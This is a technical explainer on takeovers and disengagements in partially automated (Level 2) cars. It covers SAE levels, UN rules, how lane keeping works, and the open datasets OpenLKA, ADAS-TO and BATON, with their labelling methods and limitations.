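# Driver Takeovers and Disengagements in Partially Automated Driving: What the Records Show About Where Automation Fails

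## What is a disengagement in a car that still needs its driver?

In partial driving automation, a car both steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to act. Many new cars offer it through systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot. Each time the system switches off, the car's electronics record the change, which engineers call a disengagement. The entry looks the same whether the driver wanted to turn left at a junction or the camera could no longer detect the lane. A count of disengagements therefore means little unless the reader knows how the system works and what can switch it off.

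### Who is driving

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial driving automation, it handles both, and the driver must supervise throughout. According to the chart printed in SAE Update (2022), people using these features are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The level describes the features running at a given moment, so one car can change levels several times in a trip.

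At Level 3 the car drives itself within limits, but the driver must take over when asked. SAE International (2022) tells drivers, "When the feature requests, you must drive". Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes one such system, which drives in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. Under the UN rules for these systems, reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, the car issues a "transition demand" when it needs the driver to take over, and can stop by itself if nobody responds.

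A Level 2 driver cannot count on the system to alert them when they need to take over. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply. It acknowledges that such a system may not recognise some conditions, and relies on the driver to be in control regardless. The driver is responsible throughout, so a disengagement changes only whether the system or the driver is working the wheel and pedals.

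Whether a car allows hands-free driving does not determine its level of automation. In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed hands-off assistance on motorways for systems that still need a supervising driver, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

Companies test driverless prototypes on public roads with a safety driver, usually a trained employee, whose job is to step in when the unfinished software goes wrong. The owner of a Level 2 car, by contrast, is a customer, and stepping in is part of ordinary use. The disengagement reports that California used to collect cover the prototypes, although people often quote them as if they described cars on sale.

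### Four functions with similar names

In NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the US road-safety regulator, these functions are separate:

- Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car drifts towards or over a marking. It does not steer.
- Lane keeping assistance gives a brief correction, by steering or by braking individual wheels, when the car is about to leave its lane unintentionally.
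- Lane centring assistance steers all the time to hold the car in the middle of the lane.
- Adaptive cruise control adjusts speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front.

A Level 2 system is essentially lane centring plus adaptive cruise control, but sources use the terms for lane functions inconsistently. NHTSA lists lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, while SAE International leaves it off the scale because a momentary correction is not sustained driving. Researchers who study failures on the road often use "lane keeping assist", or LKA, to mean steering that continuously holds the car in its lane, as *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) does. This continuous function is the one at issue when a car "loses" the lane.

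### How the car holds its lane

Wang and colleagues divide LKA into perception, planning and control. A forward camera films the road, and software looks for lane lines in each image. The software estimates where the lines run and the probability that it has found them, called perception confidence. The planner turns the lines into a path, normally down the middle of the lane. Some planners can work from one line if the other is missing. The controller then compares the car's position and heading with the path and commands a torque, or turning force, from the steering motor. This cycle repeats many times a second as the car moves.

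An early error affects every later stage. If the software mistakes a crack or a kerb for a lane line, the planner draws a path from the wrong line and the controller follows it, while the automation stays fully on and the log records no fault. The controller is also limited because manufacturers cap the steering torque and how fast the wheel may turn, partly so that a driver can always overpower the system. On a tight bend, these caps may not allow enough steering.

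The basic measure of the result is lane deviation, the distance between the car's centre and the centre of its lane. With d_left and d_right for the distances to the two lines, the formula is

lane deviation = (d_left + d_right) / 2

and it works only if the distances carry signs, negative to the left and positive to the right. Suppose that a lane is 3.6 m wide and the car's centre is 1.0 m from the left line and 2.6 m from the right one. Then (−1.0 + 2.6) / 2 = 0.8, so the middle of the lane lies 0.8 m to the car's right. Without the minus sign the answer would be 1.8 m, half the width of the lane, wherever the car happened to be. On nearly straight roads with clear lines, Wang and colleagues found deviations within about 0.2 m. They treat more than 0.25 m as an anomaly and more than 0.65 m as a critical failure.

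### What can end the automation

The driver can end it with the brake, the steering wheel, the accelerator or a cancel button. The system can end it because it has lost the lane, because the driver has stopped paying attention, or because a part has failed. UNECE sets out what each event must do, at a minimum, to a Level 2 system:

| Event | Effect under the UN rules |
|---|---|
| Driver brakes harder than the system | Speed control yields, and stays off until the driver takes a separate action to restore it |
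| Driver steers | Lane control yields; overriding it must take no more than 50 newtons of effort |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Speed control yields, then resumes |
| Driver presses the off switch | The system goes off, at any time |
| System finds that it has passed a limit, such as a lost lane | It goes to stand-by and notifies the driver at once |
| Driver stays inattentive | Warnings escalate, then the car brings itself to a stop; after more than one such stop the system must lock the driver out for the rest of the trip |
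| System detects a fault | Help fades out gradually if that is safe; a fault in the whole system switches it off |

Above 10 km/h, the car must ask a driver who has looked away for five seconds to look back, and must add sound or vibration within another three seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin its stop within another ten seconds, at most 18 seconds after the driver first looked away. The same regulation calls this inattention "driver disengagement," which is nearly the opposite of what the phrase suggests to someone who works with takeover data.

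The UN rules, which do not bind cars sold in the United States, let makers choose whether a system stays active or switches off when the driver overrides it. The difference is clearest in steering. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, describes cooperative steering, which lets the driver make small adjustments within the lane without deactivating the system. Other systems switch off whenever the driver steers. Most drivers believe their own car has cooperative steering, whether or not it does. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people may hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system every time they steer. If so, the design of the override affects how often drivers step in, as well as what the car records when they do.

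A driver using Super Cruise can steer to one side of the lane to avoid a pothole and then let the system resume steering, according to GM's *Super Cruise 101*, whereas a light tap on the brake ends the session. While the driver steers, the light bar on the wheel pulses blue, and Buick's *Super Cruise* describes the system in that state as still "active". Steering around the pothole would therefore produce a disengagement in a car whose steering assistance switches off as soon as the driver steers, but possibly none in a car with Super Cruise. Pressing the accelerator overrides the assistance on some cars and ends it on others, so Wang and Zhou (2026) left it out when they timed drivers' first inputs in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They add that pressing the cancel button can end the automation without any pedal or steering input.

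When the system disengages on its own, the driver may not learn why. GM TechLink's *Common Questions on Super Cruise Operation* reports that Super Cruise has 15 standard explanations for why it disengaged or is unavailable, including "No Road Information" and "Driving in Exit Lane". To see the reason for a disengagement, the driver has to press the Super Cruise button within ten seconds.

Steering and speed control do not have to stop together. On Chevrolet's cars, the driver starts adaptive cruise control first and then adds steering, as Chevrolet's *How to use Super Cruise* explains. If the steering drops out and cruise control stays on, the car keeps its speed but nothing steers it unless the driver does, and the automation has fallen from Level 2 to Level 1. In *BATON*, a dataset of 781 recorded drives, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) read separate signals for steering and speed and found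 that only one was active for 16.3% of driving time. For their main labels, they count the automation as on while either signal is active, so a loss of steering alone is not labeled as a takeover.

### One drive, with the terms attached

The following drive is invented, but its car drifts as far as one that Wang and colleagues recorded on a pale road with white markings. That car drifted 0.4 m to the right, then 0.8 m to the left as a large truck passed on its left.

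A car is travelling at 108 km/h with steering and speed control both on. The right-hand line has worn away, and perception confidence falls. The planner still produces a path, but a poor one. The car wanders right, then swings back past the middle of the lane until it is 0.8 m left of centre. If the car is 1.9 m wide and the lane 3.6 m, its left side is now 5 cm from the line, and a truck is on the other side of that line. The driver turns the wheel to the right. A fifth of a second later, the steering logic registers the driver's input as an override and switches the assistance off.

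The disengagement is the last of these events, the logged change from on to off. The log records it from the CAN bus, the car's internal network, which carries messages about speed, steering, pedals and the state of the automation. The takeover is the driver's resumption of control, and it began a fifth of a second earlier, while the system was still on. In real recordings the gap is typically even shorter. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the takeover as the on-to-off change itself in *ADAS-TO*, a dataset of takeovers from 327 drivers, while Wang and Zhou, working on a later version of the same data, separate the two moments. The distinction matters in a case like this one, because an analyst who looked only at what followed the switch-off would conclude that the system switched off before the driver took over.

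This takeover was driver-initiated because the driver's input ended the automation, and forced because the driver was reacting to a system failure. A takeover is planned when the driver ends the automation for a manoeuvre or by preference, such as to take an exit or stop at a red light. Wang and colleagues label planned takeovers "Ego" and forced ones "Non-ego", and they class every disengagement by the system itself as forced. "Driver-initiated" identifies only whose input came first, so a log that recorded nothing else would put the driver who escaped the truck in the same category as a driver who wanted to take an exit.

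### Two measures of the gap ahead

Many takeovers involve the vehicle in front, and researchers describe those with two quantities, both in seconds. Time to collision (TTC) is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. It equals the gap between them divided by the closing speed. Suppose the car in the example, at 30 m/s, is 40 m behind a van doing 25 m/s. It is closing at 5 m/s, so TTC is 40 / 5 = 8 seconds. Time headway is how long the car needs to reach the point where the van is now. It equals the gap divided by the car's own speed, which here is 40 / 30, or about 1.3 seconds.

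Time to collision and headway can indicate very different levels of danger. If the car follows the van at 15 m with both doing 30 m/s, the gap is not closing, so there is no time to collision to compute. But the headway is only half a second, and if the van braked hard, the driver would have almost no time to respond. Both measures consider only the vehicle ahead, so they leave out the truck in the next lane.

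## Where do the records of takeovers come from?

Manufacturers seldom share their logs of real-world failures, as Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) note in *OpenLKA*, an open dataset on lane keeping. California's filings were public, but they cover prototypes. Outsiders who study takeovers in ordinary cars therefore rely mostly on vehicles that researchers or volunteers have fitted with recorders. The data depend on which recorder is used, who agrees to carry it and whose software is steering.

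### Instrumented fleets

A naturalistic driving study records people driving as they ordinarily would, often in their own cars, for weeks or years. In the large American studies of the 2000s, researchers looked mainly at crashes and near-crashes. They searched the data for sudden braking and examined the moments around it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out instead to analyse whole trips, including the long, uneventful stretches in which the automation works. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes the method used in this study, known as MIT-AVT. By the 2019 version of the paper, the study included 122 drivers, 29 vehicles, 511,638 miles and 7.1 billion frames of video.

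Of the 29 vehicles, 23 were Teslas. Some participants let MIT instrument their own cars for more than a year, while others borrowed an MIT car for about a month. Borrowers had to commute on particular highways and pass checks of their criminal and driving records. They then received about an hour and a half of training and spent at least half an hour trying the systems on a highway with a researcher present. The month was meant to resemble the first weeks with a new car, but buyers don't have to do any of this, so the borrowers probably understood the systems better than most new owners do.

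The recorder is a small computer in the boot. It takes power and CAN data from the car's diagnostic port and stores video from three or four cameras. These film the driver's face, the driver's body, the road ahead and sometimes the instrument panel, because some of what the car displays never appears on the CAN bus. To avoid interfering with the car, the recorder only reads messages and doesn't send the acknowledgements that devices on a CAN bus normally return. Carmakers publish little about what the messages mean, so the recorder keeps all of them, including those that nobody at MIT can yet decode.

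Recordings of whole trips include the hours in which the automation ran and nobody intervened. Calculating a takeover rate requires these hours, known as exposure. For example, if a fleet logs 50 takeovers in rain and 200 in dry weather, but only a twentieth of its driving was in rain, the takeover rate was nearly five times as high in rain.

The drawback of MIT-AVT is that access to its data is restricted. Full members of the consortium that supports it have rights to the data, and the consortium now has more than 25 member organisations, according to MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025). They include carmakers, suppliers and insurers. Toyota, a founding member, uses the work to study how people drive with lane centring and adaptive cruise control (MIT, 2025). Researchers outside the consortium mostly have to work from the published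 analyses, and cannot relabel the takeovers or check a surprising result against the video.

One public fleet dataset is the US Federal Highway Administration's *Advanced Driver Assistance System-Equipped Vehicle Datasets Collected in Central Ohio* (2024), which covers Level 2 cars on highways and city roads. Some of the cars carried their sensors in plain view, but on another the team hid the roof-mounted laser scanner among moving boxes so that other drivers would not notice it. The cars tracked the vehicles around them, which a single forward camera cannot do. However, the agency wanted the data for traffic simulation and organised it around vehicle paths, not takeovers.

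### A recorder on the windscreen

The newer open datasets use the comma 3X, a device made by the American company comma.ai that anyone can buy. It sits behind the middle of the windscreen, films the road and connects to the car's CAN bus. It runs openpilot, the company's open-source driver-assistance software, which can steer many ordinary cars or just record data from them.

A message on a car's CAN bus consists of an identifying number and a few bytes of data, with no label showing which bytes hold, for example, the steering angle. To interpret the data, a researcher needs a definition file for that particular car. comma.ai publishes a collection of these files, OpenDBC, but it did not cover every car that Wang and colleagues tested for OpenLKA. They filled the gaps with files from public forums and with definitions adapted from similar or older models. For the rest, they grouped messages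 by number and looked for values that changed along with something the car was doing. A value that rises and falls as the driver turns the wheel, for example, is a good candidate for the steering angle. They then confirmed their guesses by watching the car under controlled conditions.

The dataset has no record of what the Ford and Kia camera systems detected of the lane. It also lacks the objects that Toyota's system detected and the state of Kia's adaptive cruise control. The group therefore runs openpilot's vision model on the same road and uses its estimates of lane position and curvature for every make. This measure is consistent across makes, but it does not show what the factory system perceived. Openpilot was consistently more confident about the lane lines than the factory systems were, so the data can show high perception confidence even when the factory camera had lost the line.

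The recording rate also limits what the records can show. The device saves a detailed log with 100 samples a second and a lighter one with 10. In the March 2026 version of ADAS-TO, Wang and colleagues had only the lighter log for 61.7% of clips. Its samples, a tenth of a second apart, are too coarse to show whether the driver pressed a pedal before or after the automation switched off when the two nearly coincide.

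The most important setting is whether openpilot is driving. In passive or "dash-cam" mode, the device reads the CAN bus and sends no commands. The manufacturer's system steers, so any failure is that of a product on sale. Wang and colleagues checked the car's electrical load and system status to confirm that the device was not disturbing it. When openpilot is engaged, its own model plans the car's path and sends commands to the steering motor, and sometimes to the throttle and brakes. The log then also includes the model's internal states and commands. But if the car drifts out of its lane, the record is evidence about openpilot in that car, and the factory lane keeping may never have been on.

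### Three open datasets

OpenLKA began as a test campaign. The first paper, *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025), covers 15 models and more than 130 hours, mostly from drives around Tampa, Florida, in the summer of 2024. A later version of the dataset has 389.1 hours from 62 models. Three experienced drivers recorded 323 of those hours (83%) in 19 models rented at Tampa's airport. They drove on two interstates and on rural two-lane roads, and kept lane keeping on whenever the car could use it without deviating badly. The device stayed in dash-cam mode, so these hours are the best open record of how factory systems steer.

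Another 49 drivers around the world contributed the remaining 66.1 hours, which include snow, frost and dust storms that could not be recorded in Tampa. Wang and colleagues describe these hours as human driving in one place and as a mixture of human driving and lane keeping in another, but in their abstract they count all 389.1 hours as steered by LKA. The 323 hours are therefore a better starting point for calculating failures per hour of lane keeping.

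ADAS-TO contains only takeovers. Each has a 20-second clip of road video and vehicle signals, covering the ten seconds before the disengagement and the ten after. The March 2026 version has 15,659 clips, or 87 hours, from 327 drivers and 163 car models, recorded between December 2019 and February 2026. Wang and colleagues drew on the daily driving of four experienced drivers, on OpenLKA, and on volunteers they found through online forums and user groups. They count drivers by the recording device's ID, so two people who share a car would probably count as one.

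In November 2026, Wang and Zhou described a version of the dataset with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 2,585 drives. Although the dataset had grown, the number of car models fell to 99 because they merged model years, trim levels and engine types. The hybrid and plug-in versions of Toyota's RAV4, for instance, became one model. They also released more signals with each clip, including extra motion data and camera calibration.

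BATON records entire drives, including the manual stretches, so it captures when drivers switch the automation on as well as when they take over. It also includes video from a camera that faces the driver. The collection started with five drivers in Tampa and reached 129 hours by its first release in April 2026. Within three months it had grown to 204.9 hours from 173 drivers. Wang and colleagues made 162.1 of those hours a fixed benchmark for testing whether software can predict these transfers of control. The benchmark contains 1,800 activations and 1,793 takeovers. Some form of automation was on for 88.8 of its hours, which works out to about one takeover for every three minutes of assisted driving.

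ADAS-TO's clips cannot be used to calculate a takeover rate, because they leave out the assisted driving between takeovers. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that estimating the absolute probability of a takeover would require continuous driving data. The clips also don't show the driver, so someone who was looking at a phone can produce the same record as someone who was watching the road.

| Collection | What it keeps | Camera on the driver | Access |
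|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-AVT | Whole trips | Yes | Consortium members |
| OpenLKA | Whole drives | No | Public |
| ADAS-TO | 20 seconds around each takeover | No | Download on request |
| BATON | Whole drives | Yes | Processed features public; raw video of the driver only after strict screening |

Protecting the privacy of the people filmed also removes some detail from the records. BATON obtained each contributor's permission for research use and let contributors withdraw their drives at any time. Its benchmark replaces GPS coordinates with descriptions such as road type, speed limit and distance to a junction. A researcher can learn that a takeover happened near a motorway ramp, but cannot look up the ramp to inspect its markings.

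### Whose driving, and whose automation?

A few drivers supply much of the data. In the March version of ADAS-TO, ten drivers account for 40.4% of the clips. They contributed about 630 clips each on average, while the median driver contributed 15. If one of the ten commutes over a badly marked bridge, that bridge may appear in the data hundreds of times and make a local problem look widespread. In BATON's benchmark, five of the 150 drivers supply 31.3% of the hours, while the median driver contributed about 25 minutes.

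Researchers can partly guard against this. Wang and colleagues recommend testing any model on drivers whose clips were not in its training data. In one analysis of how the closing gap to the car ahead relates to disengagement, Wang and Zhou left out the five drivers with the most disengagements. That removed 75 of the 308 disengagements, and the relationship held. Such a check helps with relationships between variables, but a simple percentage, such as the share of all takeovers that began with the brake, still reflects the habits of the drivers who contributed the most takeovers.

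Most contributors are also unusual drivers, in that they bought an aftermarket device, connected it to their car and agreed to share the recordings. This could bias the results in either direction, because enthusiasts may know the limits of their system and step in early, or may enjoy seeing how much it can handle and step in late. BATON has no data on age, sex or other personal characteristics, so nobody can reweight its sample to match the general population of drivers.

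The Florida tests are deliberately biased in a different way. Wang and colleagues chose "complex and demanding road segments" to expose failures, and Tampa's thunderstorms helped. This is a sensible way to find out what makes a lane-keeping system fail, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary driver would meet those conditions. OpenLKA's share of failures on worn markings therefore reflects the choice of route as much as the technology. Its drivers were also told to leave the system on, whereas an owner might switch it off at the first sign of roadworks.

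The mixture of factory and openpilot control matters most for anyone asking where automation fails. In the March version of ADAS-TO, 63.3% of clips involve only the manufacturer's system, 16.0% involve only openpilot's speed control, 19.0% have both active, and the rest are edge cases. In November the factory share was still about two-thirds. These categories are awkward for studying lane keeping because they cover whether openpilot controlled speed, not whether it steered. To find out which system was steering in a clip, an analyst has to check the control signals released with it. Openpilot also changed a good deal during the six years of recording, including a new planner in 2025, so even the clips it controlled do not all show the same system.

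BATON is much more uniform. Of its 3,593 transfers, 3,454 (96%) came from openpilot steering combined with the car's own adaptive cruise control, according to Wang and colleagues' appendix. No drive in the benchmark used openpilot for both steering and speed. Factory systems working alone account for 132 transfers in 11.7 hours. This uniformity helps in studying drivers, since nearly all of them used the same steering software. But although BATON covers 108 car models, it contains very little evidence about how those cars' own lane keeping performs.

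All three open datasets come from one group at the University of South Florida, led by Yuhang Wang and Hao Zhou, with some co-authors elsewhere. ADAS-TO includes OpenLKA recordings, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation. BATON reuses no data from either, but it uses the same device, decoding methods and volunteer community. An error in how the group decodes messages from a particular make of car could therefore affect all three datasets.

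Independent data would help, but little of it is both open and about takeovers on real roads. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wang and Zhou list an open collection of real-road Level 2 takeovers from another group when they compare their data with other resources, though both made competing datasets and so had some interest in showing a gap. The nearest European resource they name, L3Pilot, comes from trials of more highly automated cars and offers processed indicators instead of recordings of individual takeovers. TD2D, a public dataset from 2025, has 500 takeovers by 50 distracted drivers, all in a simulator. Another 2025 project recorded real driving, but it had only four drivers and no video, and it focused on when they switched the automation on.

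The Florida datasets have the same geographical gap. In the March version of ADAS-TO, 84.2% of the drives with a recorded location took place in North America, 4.5% in Europe and 3.2% in Asia. The November vehicle list includes one model from a Chinese brand, BYD's Atto 3, and none from BMW or Mercedes-Benz.

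## How is a raw driving log turned into a labelled takeover?

A recorded drive consists of video and columns of numbers, neither of which marks when the driver took over. Software has to find each takeover, and researchers then label what the driver did first and why. Labels are less reliable the more they describe what the driver intended rather than what the car did. ADAS-TO shows this well because most of its labels come from explicit rules and experts have checked some of them.

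### Finding the switch-off

For ADAS-TO, Wang and colleagues reduce each drive to one signal, E(t), which is either on or off at every moment t. They find takeovers in four steps:

1. Read two flags from the log, one for openpilot and one for the manufacturer's system. E(t) is on if either flag is on (a logical OR).
2. Merge any change that lasts less than 0.5 seconds into what surrounds it, so that a flicker does not count.
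3. Find each point where E(t) has been on for at least one second without a break and then stays off for at least one second. That point is t = 0.
4. Cut the 20-second clip centred on that point.

This produced 15,705 clips. The group discarded 46 of them, which had system errors or an invalid gear.

The time limits affect the number of takeovers counted. On the dataset's download page, Wang and colleagues give the minimum as two seconds with automation on and two seconds with it off, so anyone trying to reproduce the clips would have to test both versions. For BATON's benchmark, Wang and colleagues required at least two seconds of automation, one second of manual driving and two seconds between takeovers. These limits reduced the 2,224 raw switch-offs in the logs to 1,793 takeovers, a drop of about a fifth.

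Filters like these remove real short interruptions as well as noise. If the automation cuts out for 0.4 seconds at 108 km/h, the car travels 12 metres without it, and step 2 erases the gap. A gap of 0.7 seconds survives step 2 but fails step 3, so it doesn't produce a clip either. Dropping such gaps is reasonable in a study of drivers, since hardly anyone takes over a car for less than a second, but it discards evidence in a study of where automation fails.

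The OR is a bigger problem because it hides cases where only the automated steering stops, as BATON's main labels also do. The download page defines the flag for the manufacturer's system as the state of the car's cruise control. If lane centring cuts out on a bend while cruise control stays on, E(t) does not change, so ADAS-TO has no clip of the failure. If the driver brakes for a queue half a minute later, the procedure dates the takeover to the braking, and the ten seconds of video before it do not include the bend. The rule would also record a takeover when a driver using only cruise control brakes, even though the car had never been steering.

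BATON records steering and cruise control separately, and the two stopped at the same instant in only 244 of the 2,224 raw switch-offs (11%). In 977 cases, cruise control stopped last, so steering had already stopped or had never been on. In the other 1,003, steering stopped last. Some of these gaps may be very short, as when braking cancels cruise control and openpilot stops steering a moment later. The proportions also mostly reflect openpilot's steering, and factory systems may behave differently. Wang and colleagues release both flags, so other researchers can count a loss of steering as a separate event.

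### Which input came first?

Wang and colleagues label what triggered a takeover using three yes-or-no signals, which show whether the driver is turning the wheel, pressing the brake or pressing the accelerator. They check these only from 0.2 seconds before the switch-off to 0.5 seconds after it, and the first signal to come on is the trigger. For instance, if the brake signal comes on 0.1 seconds before the switch-off and the steering signal 0.2 seconds after it, the label is "Brake". The label is "Mixed" if two signals come on at the same moment and "System" if none comes on.

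The label "System" is misleading because it means only that the log contains no pedal or steering input in those 0.7 seconds. A driver who presses the cancel button leaves the same record. The signals that Wang and colleagues list on the download page omit the button but include the text of alerts, which might confirm some of the cases in which the system disengaged on its own.

The rule can also miss a system exit. If the system drops out by itself and the driver, who already has both hands on the wheel, corrects the steering 0.4 seconds later, the clip is labelled "Steering", as if the driver had ended the automation. The share of clips labelled "System", 13.7%, could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of system exits.

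The recording rate also affects the trigger label, because the lighter log has only seven or eight samples in the window. In that log, a driver who brakes and then steers 0.05 seconds later may appear to do both at once, in which case the clip is labelled "Mixed". Before comparing triggers between car models, it helps to check that the models have the same kind of log.

Wang and Zhou tightened the definitions in November 2026. They count steering only if the wheel is also turning faster than 2 degrees per second, which should exclude a hand resting on the rim. Their window for identifying the input at the switch-off closes 0.1 seconds afterwards, too soon to include most reactions to it. Some events still have no clear trigger. In an analysis of 308 disengagements while the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, 12 had no recorded input from ten seconds before the switch-off to two seconds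 after it. In another 54, the only input came more than two seconds before the switch-off. These 66 events, 21% of the sample, could be button presses, system exits or a mix of the two.

### Planned or forced?

The trigger alone cannot separate planned takeovers from forced ones, so Wang and colleagues used seven tests, in a fixed order, to check each clip for evidence of a planned action, such as a turn, a lane change, a roundabout, a stop at a light or sign, or a comfort stop. The tests use the indicators, steering and speed after the switch-off, and conditions before it, such as a sharp bend or low perception confidence. A clip that matches a test gets the label "planned" and skips the rest, while a clip that matches none gets the label "forced".

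Forced takeovers are therefore those left over after the tests for driver manoeuvres. A driver on an empty, straight road might press cancel because she would rather drive. She makes no manoeuvre for the tests to detect, so the rules would probably label her takeover as forced and its trigger as "System". Her choice would then appear in the data as a failure of the automation. A forced takeover may also be mislabelled as the driver's choice, since moving into the next lane to escape a hazard may match the test for a lane change.

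Four experts checked the rules on 500 clips, using the video and the vehicle signals. Each expert labelled every clip. The majority label was final, and the experts discussed two-two splits until they agreed. The rules matched the final label in 420 clips, or 84.0%. Of the clips the rules labelled as forced takeovers, 77.1% were forced according to the experts (precision). The rules found 87.5% of the clips the experts labelled as forced (recall). For planned takeovers, precision was 90.2% and recall was 81.5%.

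Only one set of whole numbers fits all of these rates:

| | Experts: planned | Experts: forced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: planned | 238 | 26 | 264 |
| Rules: forced | 54 | 182 | 236 |
| Total | 292 | 208 | 500 |

Wang and colleagues state that they chose 250 clips from each predicted class, but the published rates imply 264 and 236. If a class had 250 clips, its precision would be a multiple of 0.4%, and neither 90.2% nor 77.1% is. The discrepancy of 14 clips in each class is too small to change the overall result, but it should be corrected before anyone builds on the audit.

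If the precision measured in the audit holds, about 229 of every 1,000 clips labelled "forced" would be planned takeovers. The estimate comes from only 236 clips, so the true number could reasonably be anywhere from 180 to 290. A researcher who collects the forced clips to study automation failures should expect roughly a quarter of them to show a driver turning, stopping or changing lanes on purpose.

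The recall figure is harder to apply to other data because the audit had nearly equal numbers of clips that the rules labelled planned and forced. If the rules instead labelled 8,000 clips as planned and 2,000 as forced, then at the audit's error rates about 1,540 of the forced labels would be right, but about 790 of the clips labelled planned would also be forced takeovers. Recall would be 66%, even though each label would be as reliable as in the audit.

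The experts and the rules relied on largely the same criterion, a deliberate manoeuvre after the switch-off. The audit is therefore good evidence that the rules can detect manoeuvres, but weaker evidence about why drivers acted, because neither the experts nor the rules could establish what the driver was thinking. Most of the disagreements involved borderline clips, such as a lane change that looked like a reaction to nearby traffic.

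Rules do better when they only have to identify what the car is doing. In BATON, Wang and colleagues use them to label five-second windows with actions such as braking, turning or following another car. An expert labelled 500 windows from the video alone, without seeing the rule-based labels, and the two sets matched 96.0% of the time. Raising or lowering the rules' thresholds by 20–30% changed at most 7.5% of the labels.

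### Reviewing the clips by hand

Wang and Zhou relied much more on people for their November 2026 analysis. Rules first flagged likely turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs. Reviewers then watched the full 20 seconds of video alongside the signals. They kept 6,206 of the 16,446 clips in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle, and reviewed all 6,206 by hand.

These events are defined by what happened on the road, whether or not the driver had to act, so they are not simply a cleaner version of the forced class. The driver who pressed cancel on an empty road would still qualify. Wang and Zhou also excluded roundabouts, humps in the road and lane shifts at roadworks. Leaving out roadworks makes it easier to compare how drivers brake behind other vehicles, but it removes places where old and new lane markings may conflict.

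Human reviewers disagree as well. In a blind check, members of the team relabelled 325 clips and agreed with the existing labels 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, was 0.53. Its formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 56% of the clips. The reviewers achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on that. Wang and Zhou did not record who reviewed which clip, so some people may have been checking their own earlier work, which would tend to raise the agreement. The check used different labels from the March audit, so its 79.4% is not directly comparable with the rules' 84.0%. But it does suggest that some of the rules' errors are in clips that people would also find hard to classify.

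The reviewed events also give the best measurement of whether the driver or the automation acted first. Wang and Zhou subtract the time of the driver's first braking or steering from the time of the disengagement. A positive result means the driver acted while the automation was still on, which happened in 65.6% of the events with braking or steering. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 2.4 metres.

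In the other 34.4% of events, the braking or steering began at the same moment as the disengagement or after it, but this order doesn't prove that the system initiated the disengagement. The driver may have pressed cancel and then steered, or the car may have sent its brake message slightly late. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that small differences depend on how the signals are timed and processed, and the median lead is shorter than the gap between samples in the lighter log.

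### Labelling the road with an AI model

The car's signals do not show whether the markings were worn or the road was wet. That information has to come from the video, and hundreds of hours are too much to label by hand, so the Florida group uses vision-language models (VLMs), AI systems that take images and text and can answer questions about a scene.

Wang and colleagues labelled the frames in OpenLKA with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it each frame along with the frames just before and after it, because a wiper or water droplet that hides a lane line in one frame may have moved by the next. They prompted the model to act as a transport expert and reason step by step, and included some worked examples. The model then assigned a label in each of ten categories, such as lane markings, which could be intact, partially worn or worn out.

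The choice of labels limits what researchers can learn from them. The weather labels are rain, dust, clear and snow, and the lighting labels are daylight, night and night with lights. The group also lists fog, sun glare and dusk among its test conditions, but none of these has a label. A researcher who wants to know how often lane keeping fails in glare would have to go back to the video.

To check GPT-4o's labels, Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 2,000 images selected to cover every category. The model's labels matched theirs more than 94% of the time overall and more than 85% in each category. When the labels differed, GPT-4o's was often more severe. Wang and colleagues consider this caution helpful for designing safe systems, but it biases measurements of what causes failures.

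Mislabelling good roads as worn can exaggerate the share of failures that happen on worn roads and understate the failure rate there. Suppose that 1,000 km of a 10,000 km test has worn markings, and that lane keeping fails 100 times on those roads and 90 times on the other 9,000 km. The model correctly identifies all the worn roads, but also labels 900 km of good road as worn, along with the nine failures that happened there. The share of failures on "worn" roads rises from 53% to 57%, but the failure rate on them falls from 10 to 5.7 per 100 km because the category now includes so much good road.

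For ADAS-TO, Wang and colleagues used a vision-language model to identify the hazard in 285 clips they had selected as critical. The model received frames from five, three and one seconds before the driver's first input, along with the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, time to collision and headway. They collected three answers for each clip and combined them into a consensus with a confidence score. In one example, the consensus was "Hard Braking" and "Slow Vehicle", with a confidence of 0.9.

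A model can give the same answer several times and still be wrong. If each answer is correct 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three answers will be correct 89.6% of the time. But three answers from the same model about the same frames are likely to share errors. A model that misclassifies a barrier's shadow as a faded line may do so all three times. If the three answers always agreed, the majority would be correct only 80% of the time. A confidence score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only after someone has compared such scores with human labels.

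The measurements in the prompt create another problem. Even without the video frames, a low time to collision indicates that the car was closing quickly on the vehicle in front. The label "Slow Vehicle" therefore partly restates the number that put the clip in the critical group. Running the model again without the measurements could show how many labels change. Wang and colleagues describe the hazard labels as "intentionally lightweight" and plan to refine them with human annotation.

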